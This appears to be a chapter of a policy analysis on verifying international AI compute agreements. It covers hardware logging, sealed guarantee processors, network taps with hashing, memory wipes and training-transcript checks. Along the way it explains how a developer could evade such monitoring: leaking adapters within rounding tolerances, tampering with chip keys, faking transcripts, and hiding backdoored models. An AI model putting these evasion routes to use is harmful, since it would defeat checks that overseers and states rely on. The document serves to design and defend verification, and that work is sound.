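Certificates and snapshots both eventually require someone to examine the developer's data or weights. Confidential Computing, a hardware feature, could allow this without revealing them. The developer and the verifier first agree on a program, which both can read in advance. Each then supplies encrypted inputs that only this program, running on a specific chip, can decrypt. The hardware prevents anyone from seeing or changing the computation while the program runs, then signs the result to confirm which program produced it. The verifier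 might learn only "pass" or "fail". The UK AI Security Institute has worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, to try this on a small scale for confidential safety tests.

The H100 has dedicated hardware for encrypting data travelling between the chip and the rest of its server, which is enough for Confidential Computing on one chip. According to O'Gara and colleagues, doing the same across several chips would probably require similar hardware on NVLink, the fast connection between them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) noted that existing versions of Confidential Computing for AI chips still didn't support jobs on several chips at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Large training runs on the older chips therefore can't use it. A model small enough to fit on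 a single H100 could be trained with it, but only if the developer chose to do so.

### What chips on sale in 2026 can do

Much of the technology needed for logging is already on the market. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and the British chip designer Graphcore have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, which includes secure boot, and many chips track quantities such as energy use and clock cycles. However, the attestation in Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence does not help determine what a chip has trained.

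No chipmaker appears to log workloads in the way Shavit or Baker and colleagues propose. The best recent evidence is indirect, because it concerns serving models rather than training them. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for vendors that attach a certificate to each of a model's outputs, tying it to the input, the weights and the hardware setup. It found none and concluded that the idea still needs research and development. The closest commercial equivalents were signatures that Anthropic and Google attach to parts of their models' intermediate reasoning, which don't cover the whole process. A certificate for one answer should be simpler to produce than one for months of training on thousands of chips, so a product for training is unlikely to exist already. Baker and colleagues do, though, mention a limited open-source version of workload certificates from 2023.

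### The security record

Existing features would also have to withstand attacks by the chip's own user. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip security mostly protects the user against outsiders. In this case, the user under suspicion has physical access to the chip and may have a state's resources. Much of the research on physical tampering concerns smart cards and other small devices, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and needs constant cooling.

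Chip security features have also failed against ordinary attackers. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a security component with a high certification. Researchers have found many holes in SGX, Intel's early version of Confidential Computing, and Baker and colleagues list failures of secure boot at Apple, SpaceX and Nvidia, among others. For 2024 alone, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities across its own and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and for the hardware that anchors a chip's security. Security has improved somewhat. In the early 2010s iPhone owners routinely bypassed secure boot to install unapproved software, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update.

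Baker and colleagues judged in 2025 that the security features of current and next-generation AI chips, which should include most of those on sale in 2026, were unlikely to be robust. They partly blamed industry practice. Nvidia had no program to pay outsiders who reported flaws, and companies that did have one seldom paid more than $100,000, even for critical hardware flaws. Nvidia's AI chips also lacked a hardware security module, a part of the chip that handles only security and is therefore simpler to protect. The experts they interviewed often recommended adding one, although one expert said that researchers had broken every such module they had obtained. Security features can also slow a chip or delay its release, and customers pay for speed.

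### Untrusted supply chains and the cost of replacement

In an agreement between rival states, the verifier may not trust the company that designed the chip or the one that made it. China would have little reason to believe that an Nvidia chip in an American data center was logging accurately, and the United States would have the same doubt about a Huawei chip in China. Shavit worries that a chipmaker and a developer could collude on firmware with a hidden way to disable logging. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier might check a random sample of chips by taking them apart layer by layer, scanning each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the result with the disclosed design. A modern chip has up to 100 layers, so the verifier would probably examine only the security components. It would also have to search the disclosed design itself for backdoors.

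Open designs would reduce the verifier's work. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use Caliptra, an openly published design for the component that anchors a chip's security. The verifier would still need to confirm that the chip actually relied on this component rather than including it as a decoy.

A regulator that checks companies in its own country has an easier task if it trusts the chipmaker and the chipmaker is independent of the developer. The chipmaker isn't always independent. Google develops frontier models and designs its own AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues list chip projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. If a company trains on chips it designed, the company being inspected also wrote the firmware that records its activity.

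A chipmaker can fix some firmware flaws with an update, but generally can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, under something like a global treaty, would cost $120 billion. At the same price, a single developer with 10,000 chips would pay $300 million. It would be cheaper to wait for companies to replace their AI chips, which they do every few years anyway. But a new chip design can take several years to reach production, and until then factories keep making chips without the new features.

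Developers may also resist for reasons other than cost. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s with a built-in way for government agencies to listen to phone calls. Privacy objections and weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide use. A chip that reports to a regulator would remind many people of it, even if the regulator received only hashes.

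### Tamper evidence and random inspection

Defenders of on-chip records reply that the chips don't have to be unbreakable. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish between tamper-proof hardware, which no relevant attacker has the resources to break, and tamper-evident hardware, which an attacker can break but an inspector can quickly and cheaply tell has been broken. Baker and colleagues require only that secure boot be tamper-evident, if inspectors check chips at random. Shavit makes the same argument. Most physical attacks on a chip leave damage that would be nearly impossible to hide, especially if the chip's packaging shows any attempt to open it.

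This suits the covert adversary that Shavit assumes. To hide a run, the developer would have to tamper with every chip used in it, and an inspector would need to find only one. Inspections for tampering also have an advantage over checks for missing chips, because the developer can't undo physical damage, and every later inspection is another chance to find it. But chips regularly fail in large clusters, so inspectors would also have to examine discarded chips. Otherwise the developer could scrap the tampered chips as ordinary failures.

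This seems to me a sound defense against physical attacks only if inspectors can recognize the damage, and nobody has shown that they can do so at scale on current AI chips.

Software attacks are a bigger gap. The student who broke Intel's module did it from a laptop, and Shavit acknowledges that attackers can sometimes work out a chip's secret key from indirect measurements, such as calculation times. Anyone with the key can sign false logs without leaving marks on the chip's packaging. Baker and colleagues therefore require secure boot to reveal digital as well as physical tampering. That standard is much harder to meet, and inspecting the packaging can't confirm that a chip meets it.

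### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would move the record-keeping to a second chip. In the design that Petrie and colleagues describe, a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside, so it can read all the data and instructions that go in or out. It can also read some of what happens inside the chip. The processor's design would be open for anyone to examine. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign anything. The circuit could also permanently disable the AI chip.

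The processors in different enclosures could combine their records to support a single claim, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact figure. They could also certify that no model above some threshold had ever been trained on a given set of chips. A promise not to retrain would require a similar certification, but with a threshold of almost zero. Petrie and colleagues list as a limitation that FlexHEG could govern only the frontier of AI.

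The processor could enforce rules as well as keep records. For example, it might block the AI chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. The parties would decide who sets the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner alone to a group of states.

A separate processor avoids some of the conflict between speed and security, because it doesn't have to be fast enough to train models. But the enclosure has to let out a lot of heat, and technicians can't easily reach a broken part inside it. Even if each of 10,000 enclosures gave only one false alarm every ten years, the data center would have nearly three a day, and each might erase a chip's keys.

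*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also covers less demanding versions, including hardware added to existing chips, changes to firmware or software alone, and a design that repurposes the network interface controller, which connects a server to the network. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, though they expect early ones to be less secure and limited to simpler rules. The work is still at an early stage. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in research grants for FlexHEG in 2024, about the price of 140 H100s.

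## Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

A verifier that doesn't trust the chips can instead record the traffic on the cables into and out of the cluster. A training run needs data, and if the chips sit in a closed building, that data has to come in by cable. For the run to be useful, the new weights or the retrained model's answers have to go out the same way. A complete record of this traffic would therefore contain traces of almost any secret run worth doing. The verifier could make the record with its own equipment, even for chips that are already installed.

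*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design. It puts a network tap, a device that copies or hashes the data passing along a cable, on every link between the cluster and the outside world, but not on the much faster cables between the chips. A secret computation could therefore still run inside the cluster, but the design is meant to stop its results from leaving without a record.

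### From the cable to the hash

A user's question to a model arrives in packets, small units of data that each carry a header with addresses and technical settings. A gateway at the edge of the data center decrypts the packets, which then pass through the tap on their way to the chips.

The tap first overwrites any packet header fields that can hold almost any value, since they could carry a hidden message. The gaps between packets could carry a message too, so the tap holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It also hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate fiber. The model's answer goes through the same process on its way out. The verifier never receives the question or the answer. The developer stores both, with a note of which hashes cover them.

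Each hash covers an agreed number of packets. If that number is 150, and two answers take 120 and 70 packets, the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 packets of the second. With larger groups, the developer stores fewer hashes but has to repeat more work when the verifier asks about one. With a single hash per month, the developer would have to reproduce a month of traffic. Very small groups could let the verifier work out the contents from the hash. If a hash covered only one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matches. Guessing the contents this way is infeasible at 100 packets per hash.

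### Why neither side has to trust the other's chips

The developer will worry that a tap built by the verifier leaks company secrets, and the verifier will worry that one built by the developer skips some traffic. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* proposes solving this with optical splitters, which divide the light from one fiber between two. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together, with no circuits that could hide anything, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

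The verifier supplies the device in the tap that calculates the hashes. A splitter on the device's outgoing fiber gives the developer a copy of everything it sends, and the developer calculates the same hashes from its own data to confirm that the device is sending nothing else. The light could still carry a hidden message in its timing or color, so the developer passes the hashes through its own relay, which resends them at regular times. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the relay hasn't changed the hashes.

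Anyone who chose the random values that overwrite the header fields could use them to send a message. To prevent this, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the tap combines the two, so neither side controls the result.

This avoids most of the supply-chain problem with on-chip logging. Each side still needs some simple processors that it trusts, but no state has to prove to a rival that a complicated chip contains no backdoor.

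### Opening a random sample

The verifier uses the hashes by asking, perhaps months later, to see the data behind some of them. Cankaya proposes that the developer load that data into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both parties secure, with no uncontrolled outside connections. The cluster would be in the developer's building and might fill only three server racks.

The trusted cluster contains three separate systems, one each for the developer, the verifier and a third party, built from different suppliers' parts. Each system checks that the data matches the hash, reassembles the question and answer, repeats the computation, and tests the result against the agreed rules. A verdict leaves the room only if all three systems agree. If nothing is wrong, the verdict might contain only the hashes the systems checked.

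Repeating the computation at a reasonable speed requires AI chips, and perhaps neither side trusts them. Cankaya proposes having a much simpler, trusted computer give the AI chip the inputs but not the answer the developer claimed. Without that answer, even a tampered chip can produce a match only by doing the calculation.

As with random inspections of chips, the odds of finding a false record depend on the share of records that are false, however large the cluster is. If 3,000 checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of the records are false. With 10,000 checks, the limit falls to 0.03%. Random checks work well against a model that a developer secretly retrained and then served to everyone. But if the retrained model answered only one request in 100,000, 3,000 checks would have about a 3% chance of including one of its answers.

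Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually replace the trusted cluster. Such a proof shows that someone did a calculation correctly without revealing the private data used in it. Cankaya estimates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could produce about 11,000 proofs a day for a model with 13 billion weights. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. But the proofs work with whole numbers, and reproducing an AI chip's exact rounding in them is still an open problem.

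### Why totals are too coarse

All this is much more complex than metering how much a cluster computes. Cankaya thinks it is necessary because states might want to agree on rules that require models to reason in human-readable text, let only approved models run, or ban uses such as covert influence campaigns. A model's training FLOP, or the share of a cluster's compute that goes to training, reveals little about whether such rules are being followed. For example, an approved model does much the same arithmetic whether it is writing propaganda or advertising copy. The records therefore have to identify each forward pass and link it to a time and a piece of hardware. Cankaya isn't certain about this and asks readers whether the proposal is too ambitious.

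I think recording a cluster's inputs and outputs can expose a broken promise not to retrain a model, even when compute accounting would miss it. A fine-tuning run of three chip-hours is too small to notice in the monthly total for 10,000 chips, but each answer from the retrained model is recorded separately, and rerunning the question on the declared weights may not reproduce it. However, a model with a backdoor might answer nearly every question in the same words as the original. Cankaya suggests also recording a compressed version of the model's intermediate numbers, which can differ even when the words don't. That would give the verifier a chance to detect changed weights before anyone triggers the backdoor.

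### Guards, cameras and cost

The taps are useless if data can get past them, so the method depends on the building. Cankaya would continuously monitor

- the outside perimeter
- everyone who enters or leaves, and every device they touch
- the cabling of the taps
- radio and sound coming from the servers.

Inspectors would also examine random samples of the splitters, the sensors and any tamper-evident seals. Cankaya doubts that seals alone will soon be good enough to reveal tampering by a state, so cameras, sensors or guards would have to monitor the equipment whenever it was in use.

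The closed area can be as small as a few hundred chips for serving models. Monitoring a large training run requires either an area that holds the whole run or extra taps on the internal cables, which carry so much data that the taps could probably only sample it. A small retraining run fits easily inside one area, so the taps at the area's boundary would record only the data entering and leaving.

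Cankaya wants the retrofit to cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, because governments and companies are unlikely to accept much more. It should also use parts already on sale, so that installation takes weeks or months. Storage is one of the larger costs. For 100,000 chips, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a year of outgoing traffic would fill 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, which would cost about €22.5 million. The chips would cost $3 billion at $30,000 each, so storage alone would take up most of a 1% budget. The estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes that every token travels in about 200 bytes of packaging, nearly all of which the developer could compress or reconstruct. Guards and inspectors would cost extra.

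### What exists so far

Cankaya and colleagues have tested their tap only in simulation, where it handled about 39 megabits per second. A common type of data center link carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. The researchers expect a working demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

Some of the necessary components already exist. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans packet headers and timing at 100 gigabits per second, and the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial taps in Frankfurt to record trading traffic. According to Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, mid-range programmable chips can hash traffic at the speeds of the fastest current links. Splitting the light on a cluster's internal cables is less certain to work, because each copy is weaker than the original signal. The engineering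 company Amodo Design is investigating whether enough light would remain.

No one seems to have combined these parts in a working data center or had experts try to defeat the combined system. Until someone does, premise 2 is no better established for taps than for on-chip logs, although taps seem quicker to build and test.

### Results small enough to leak

Even with a perfect tap, the developer could still send some data out undetected, because the chips' rounding errors depend on the order in which they add numbers. A verifier that repeats a computation and gets a slightly different result may have to accept the difference as rounding error, and the developer could hide information within that tolerance. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the remaining capacity at about 0.1 bits per token, or roughly half a percent of what a token can carry. For 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a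 second, that is 40 megabits per second, assuming the chips are fully busy and the developer controls all their output.

One possible threshold for how much of a cluster's output may leave it is 0.01%, based on large-scale reinforcement learning. Monitored chips could generate the text for such a run while hidden chips elsewhere updated the weights. The developer could discard most of the text, but published experiments show that training already suffers when only one-sixteenth of it is kept, which is far more than the threshold would let out.

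A LoRA adapter is much less data to conceal than a full set of model weights. The table compares a 100-megabyte adapter with the 350 gigabytes of weights in a model the size of GPT-3.

| Leak from a site with 200,000 chips | Rate | 100 MB adapter | 350 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present tolerance for rounding | 40 megabits per second | 20 seconds | 19 hours |
| Tolerance cut to 0.01% | 0.7 megabits per second | 19 minutes | 46 days |
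| Radio, power lines and similar | 1 kilobit per second | 9 days | 89 years |
| Pretended hardware failures | 1 kilobit per day | 2,200 years | 7.7 million years |

The third row uses the level of physical leakage that Cankaya thinks defenders can realistically stay below. Keeping leaks to that level would protect a large model very well, but an adapter could still leave the cluster within two weeks.

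Exact recomputation would remove the tolerance. According to Cankaya, the developer would have to record the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how it divided the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes while a model is being served. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that gives identical results however many requests the chips process together, apparently with little loss of speed. Exact recomputation therefore looks achievable for served models, though nobody has shown it across a whole data center.

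Incoming traffic is harder to restrict because users' questions and files vary too much for a tap to rewrite them safely. Cankaya and colleagues therefore set no limit on hidden messages in that direction. The ten million tokens in the earlier fine-tuning example are about 40 megabytes of text, which is very little for a data center to receive.

An adapter also doesn't have to leave the cluster if the developer runs it on the chips that trained it. Its effects then appear in the answers sent to users, and the verifier has to rely on recomputing a sample of those answers.

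### Memory wipes

A developer could keep a secret model in the cluster's memory for months while slowly sending data in or out. A memory wipe would erase it. The verifier sends the servers a starting number, which they use to calculate enough numbers to fill their memory. The verifier then asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows very little time for the reply. A server that has kept something else in memory will be missing some of the numbers. After the wipe, the developer reloads the declared model.

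To hinder large training runs, wipes might have to happen every few minutes. Suppose that taps limit each rack to 100 kilobytes per second, except when loading declared models. Loading a secret 3-gigabyte section of a model would then take more than eight hours, and even a 100-megabyte adapter would take 17 minutes, so these wipes would erase either one before it finished loading.

The tests so far fall well short of that frequency. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes a full trial on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The trial erased more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of memory, as well as an attached drive. The company also measured how fast a server with Nvidia's H200 chips could do the calculations. It then estimated that wiping one tray of the newer GB200 system would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks.

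Wipes are slow because each number must be hard to recalculate. Otherwise, a server could delete the numbers, keep its secret model, and work out the answers when asked. Amodo Design assumes that a reply takes one millisecond, in which the server's main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes. The scheme therefore uses only numbers that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recover. Most intermediate results would take fewer, so the server has to discard them. In an early configuration, the server had to calculate about 2,000 times as many numbers as it stored, which would have taken 61 hours for 130 gigabytes. Dividing the memory into smaller sections reduced the time.

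Disks are even slower to wipe. Amodo Design's one-terabyte test drive had an advertised write speed of 4,000 megabytes per second, but it averaged about 160 over the whole disk. At that rate, wiping the 15 terabytes in a GB200 tray could take more than 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once might help, as might keeping storage outside the closed area. All devices that can exchange data, including network switches with their own memory, have to be wiped at the same time, or the developer could move the secret model from one to another.

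Wipes also leave some data in place, because the server needs an operating system and drivers to carry them out. Amodo Design expects to reduce the unwiped portion to less than one gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte). That is too small for any large model but could hold ten 100-megabyte adapters. Wipes therefore seem more promising against large secret models than against a small retraining run.

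### Telling a fault from a violation

Training runs on large clusters are often interrupted. While training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips would have about five a day, and one of 200,000 would have about 96. If the verifier recomputed 10,000 answers a day and one in 1,000 failed to match for innocent reasons, it would have ten more cases to investigate every day.

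Treating each one as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya compares the danger to the mistaken belief, before the 2003 invasion, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. But dismissing them all would remove the deterrent.

Cankaya distinguishes three kinds of failure. If the developer can't produce the data behind a hash, it fails the check outright. If the data matches the hash but the computation gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical problem. If the systems in the trusted cluster disagree with each other, no verdict is released, and the disagreement has to be investigated. Each disagreement reveals one bit of information, so a dishonest verifier could cause them deliberately. The parties would therefore also need to agree on how many to tolerate.

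Even the first kind can be ambiguous. A year of traffic from 100,000 chips would fill about 45,000 hard drives, and some of them will fail. Unless the developer kept a second copy of everything, it could plausibly blame missing records on a failed drive.

The pattern of mismatched answers should help the verifier tell a hardware fault from retrained weights. A flipped bit usually spoils one answer, while retrained weights would affect every answer the model gave, at least in the intermediate numbers. After a mismatch, the verifier could open more hashes from the same chips and hour. One mismatch among hundreds of good results would suggest a fault, but a long run of mismatches would be harder to explain that way. This works less well if the retrained model handled only a few requests.

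Cankaya proposes testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are normal. The two sides would agree in advance on a series of steps that require increasing disclosure and end in a finding of error or intent. The steps still lack detail, and deterrence depends on them as much as on the taps.

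## Checking that declared runs took place as described

Suppose a developer declares a training run of one million chip-hours. If the run took only 900,000, the developer could have used the other 100,000 for anything, and they would still appear accounted for. If the run never happened, the same is true of the whole million. Even a 1% overstatement would cover 10,000 chip-hours, more than 3,000 times the three chip-hours needed for the fine-tune in the first section. Compute accounting therefore works only if the verifier can establish that the declared runs took place as described.

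The main evidence is the training transcript. Shavit's version also records the order in which the chips used the data and the seed for any random choices. It includes intermediate weights as checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights from different points in the run. Developers already save checkpoints so that they can resume after a failure.

Repeating a whole run and comparing the final weights would usually fail as a check, because an honest repeat of a long run ends with different weights. It would also be expensive. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined.

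### Repeating parts of a run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed repeating only parts of the run. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove that it had done the training, since a thief would have the final weights but no record of how training reached them. Their method works as follows:

1. The prover saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings, which data each step used, and a hash of that data.
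2. It encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs and timestamps it.
3. The verifier checks where the starting weights came from.
4. The verifier loads a checkpoint, repeats the next k steps, and measures how far the result is from the next saved checkpoint.
5. If the distance is below a set tolerance, the segment passes.

The third step is particularly important for fine-tuning, because an undisclosed run could already have altered the model that fine-tuning starts from. Jia and colleagues therefore also require a proof for the starting weights and for every earlier model they came from, back to a random start. For runs that supposedly began with random weights, they use a statistical test to check that the weights look random. The image classifier ResNet-50 failed this test after a single training step, when it could barely do better than guessing.

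For the fourth step, Jia and colleagues chose the segments in which the weights had changed most, because a forger's shortcuts tend to produce large changes. According to Shavit, later researchers found ways to evade this method. Baker and colleagues would choose the segments at random. With 59 checks, the chance of including at least one false segment is about 95% if 5% of all segments are false, but only about 6% if 0.1% are.

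### Why two honest runs differ

The cause is the rounding described in the previous section, which depends on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums among thousands of parallel calculations. According to *Verde* (2025), a paper on checking machine-learning programs, the order can depend on a chip's number of cores, its memory capacity and how a program arranges data in memory.

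Each discrepancy is tiny, but the next training step starts from slightly different weights, so the discrepancies grow. Jia and colleagues measured this on ResNet-20, a small image classifier that they trained for 78,000 steps. They compared the error with the distance between two models trained separately on the same data. When they repeated one step at a time from the saved weights, the error was about 0.1% of that distance. When they repeated the entire run, it was about 96%, so a faithful rerun ended almost as far from the original as a separately trained model. A "deterministic" software setting reduced this to 57%, but it slowed training and made the model less accurate.

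The tolerance must therefore be larger than the largest error from an honest repeat and smaller than the distance between unrelated models. Shorter segments allow a tighter tolerance but require more storage. For these small models, one checkpoint per pass through the data was enough. Any change to the training that moves the weights by less than the tolerance will pass.

### The memorization test and the data order

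A developer hiding a training run is harder to catch than someone who has stolen a model. The thief has only the final weights and wants to spend less than the original training cost, while the developer also has the true training transcript and may be willing to spend more. Choi and colleagues designed their tests for the developer's case, and many of the checks that Baker and colleagues listed in 2025 come from those tests.

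The first test relies on the fact that a model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on the training text

where loss is the model's prediction error. Memorization of a segment's data is usually highest at the first checkpoint after that segment, and then fades. If a developer claims to have trained on certain data between two checkpoints, the verifier can check whether memorization of that data rises at the right point.

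These calculations need only forward passes, which take about a third of the compute of training on the same text. The verifier does four sets for each segment, each on 1% as much text as the segment contains. The total is 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3% of the original run's compute. Repeating suspicious segments takes additional compute.

The second measure fixes the starting weights and the order of the data with a seed computed from the dataset. The developer hashes each piece of training data, then hashes the results together with a random number to get the seed. Changing a single character in one document would produce a completely different order. If the developer later claimed to have used another dataset, the pattern of memorization in the checkpoints would not match the order required by that dataset.

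Choi and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens and saved at 18 checkpoints. They also examined the published checkpoints of three Pythia models, with 70 million to 1 billion weights, whose developer had released the exact order of the training data. The table shows the false transcripts they tried on GPT-2.

| False transcript | Case tested | What exposed it |
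|---|---|---|
| Two separate runs presented as one | Switch after the 9th checkpoint | A jump in the weights, and no memorization of data from before the switch |
| Invented checkpoints | Artificial weights after the 5th checkpoint | No memorization of the claimed data |
| Less training data than declared | 5%, 50% or 95% missing | Too little memorization |
| More training data than declared | One segment with 50% more text of the same kind, or 5% more from a collection of computer code | An unusually large change in the weights, which retraining confirmed |

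Extra data is the hardest to detect because the verifier can't test for memorization of text it doesn't have. It has to rerun a segment of training that contains the extra data, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss a modest addition to a few segments. They also say the method can't yet detect inserted backdoors. Memorization was weaker near the end of training, although it was still clear in the largest Pythia model.

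These experiments were small. By the formula in the first section, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 1/48,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3. Choi and colleagues present their tests as a first proposal and don't claim to have proved them secure.

### Exact repetition

Since then, researchers have worked on removing the tolerance. If two honest runs give identical weights down to the last bit, the verifier can treat any difference as a fault or a false declaration. *Verde* describes RepOps, a software library that makes different chips do their additions in the same order.

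In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) used RepOps to train a language model with 1.61 billion weights. They made the data order independent of the number of chips, and calculated every random number from a seed and a position so that all machines get the same numbers. They published the data, the code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an Nvidia chip, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer and check whether the result matches exactly.

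Repeating the entire run on one such machine isn't feasible, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. That suits a model with public data, but a company that keeps its data secret would need the steps repeated in a trusted cluster. A cluster of 200 H100s running at full speed would take about 18 days to repeat GPT-3's training and about 19 months to repeat a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. For the largest runs, the verifier would still have to check a sample, and exact repetition can't verify the segments outside that sample.

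Exactness also slows the original training. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) puts OPEN-1B's running time at 5.2 to 6.8 times that of conventional training. Nvidia's Megatron Core software has a reported overhead of only 2%, but it guarantees the same result only if the verifier uses the same hardware and divides the work among the chips in the same way.

CertiSum needs less computation than OPEN-1B's method because it uses 4-bit numbers. The products of such numbers have so few digits that a chip can often add them without rounding, in which case the order of addition doesn't affect the result. In the tests, 99.2% of the results of matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, were calculated without rounding. CertiSum runs a quick check on whether each result is exact and recalculates any that the check can't confirm. For some operations, where the check would rarely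 succeed, it uses the slower exact calculation from the start.

Rhyner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD chips and again on Nvidia chips, and got identical weights. In speed tests on three models with 8 to 14 billion weights, training with CertiSum took 12% to 61% longer than ordinary 4-bit training on larger inputs. It was still faster than the 16-bit training they compared it with. If these results hold for longer runs and larger models, the extra time needed for exact repetition will be much less of an obstacle than OPEN-1B suggests.

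Similar work covers deployed models. Rhyner and colleagues list software from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that gives the same answer regardless of how many requests the chips process together, but takes 1.6 to 2.1 times as long. A 2026 system called TBIK also keeps answers the same under some changes in how the model is divided among chips, with an overhead of 22% to 63%. Baker and colleagues would also require every model in large-scale use to have a declared training history. The verifier could then repeat a sample of answers to confirm that the deployed model is the one the declared run produced.

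### Reinforcement learning

The data order can be fixed in advance only if the data already exists. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its training data during the run, and that data depends on its weights at the time. Choi and colleagues therefore exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol. Shavit raises the same problem with a proposal that developers commit to their data and settings before training, when they can't yet know what weights the run will produce.

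The verifier can still repeat a segment of reinforcement learning if the developer has saved the model's answers and their scores. However, the verifier is no longer protected against a second, false transcript that leads to the same weights. The fixed data order was supposed to make such a transcript infeasible to find.

A partial solution is to treat the run as a series of datasets. Choi and colleagues suggest that a developer who receives data in batches could commit to each batch before training on it and use the batch's hash to set a new order for its data. This works only if every batch is large enough that the developer can't try possible orders until it finds one that suits it. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the data was produced instead. Reproducing answers exactly should help, since the verifier could load a checkpoint, run it with the recorded prompts and random seed,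 and check whether it produces the recorded answers. The verifier would also have to repeat the scoring.

The software that generates answers for training often differs from the software that trains the model on them. Rhyner and colleagues note that the two can assign different probabilities to the same text. A verifier would need the exact versions of both.

### Claims of work that was never done

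A transcript can give the right final weights and still overstate the compute. Baker and colleagues discuss three kinds of inflated claim and propose a check for each:

- If the developer claims to have done the same work more often than it did, the verifier can look for duplicate or nearly duplicate declarations and require these to be rare.
- If the declared code includes calculations that contribute nothing to the result, the verifier can search the code for them. It can also compare the model's performance with scaling laws, which predict roughly how much a model improves with additional compute.
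- If the developer claims to have run a model but obtained its answers more cheaply, the verifier can ask for the intermediate numbers from the forward pass and recalculate them.

Baker and colleagues consider the second kind the hardest to detect. Scaling laws are probably too imprecise to reveal an overstatement of 1%, which could cover thousands of small fine-tunes. Detecting it would depend on the search of the code.

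To make that search easier, they would require training code to follow a standard structure, with separate parts for the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update. The verifier could replace the backward pass with its own version and check whether the results matched. It could then concentrate on the forward pass, where the developer has more freedom. The standard structure could be slower, so the developer might also have to submit a second version of the code that runs at the original speed.

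Shavit adds that the verifier can keep some of its tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity. The developer then has to commit to a transcript without knowing all the tests it will face. That uncertainty may deter a covert adversary even if no single test is reliable.

These checks are partly circular. Baker and colleagues count compute accounting among the defenses against false transcripts because it limits the compute available for making them, but the accounts depend on accurate transcripts. Premises 3 and 4 therefore have to be checked together, and a large error in one weakens the evidence for the other.

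### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Zero-knowledge proofs, discussed in the previous section for served models, could in principle also replace re-execution of training. The developer would commit to its data, code and starting weights by hash, train the model, and prove that these inputs lead to the final weights. The proof would cover every step, whereas re-execution usually covers a sample. In practice, no one could produce a valid proof if the inputs led to different weights.

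Proving a run correct would share some of re-execution's limits. Neither method shows that the data was harmless or that the chips did nothing else. A developer could also prove a run correct while overstating the chip-hours it used.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. In 2023, Shavit judged cryptographic methods far too inefficient for the largest training runs, and Choi and colleagues called the related methods for proving outsourced computations impractically slow. Cankaya's more recent estimate for serving a model with 13 billion weights suggests that such methods are still far from practical. It works out at about 13 chip-minutes per proof, and each proof covers only one request.

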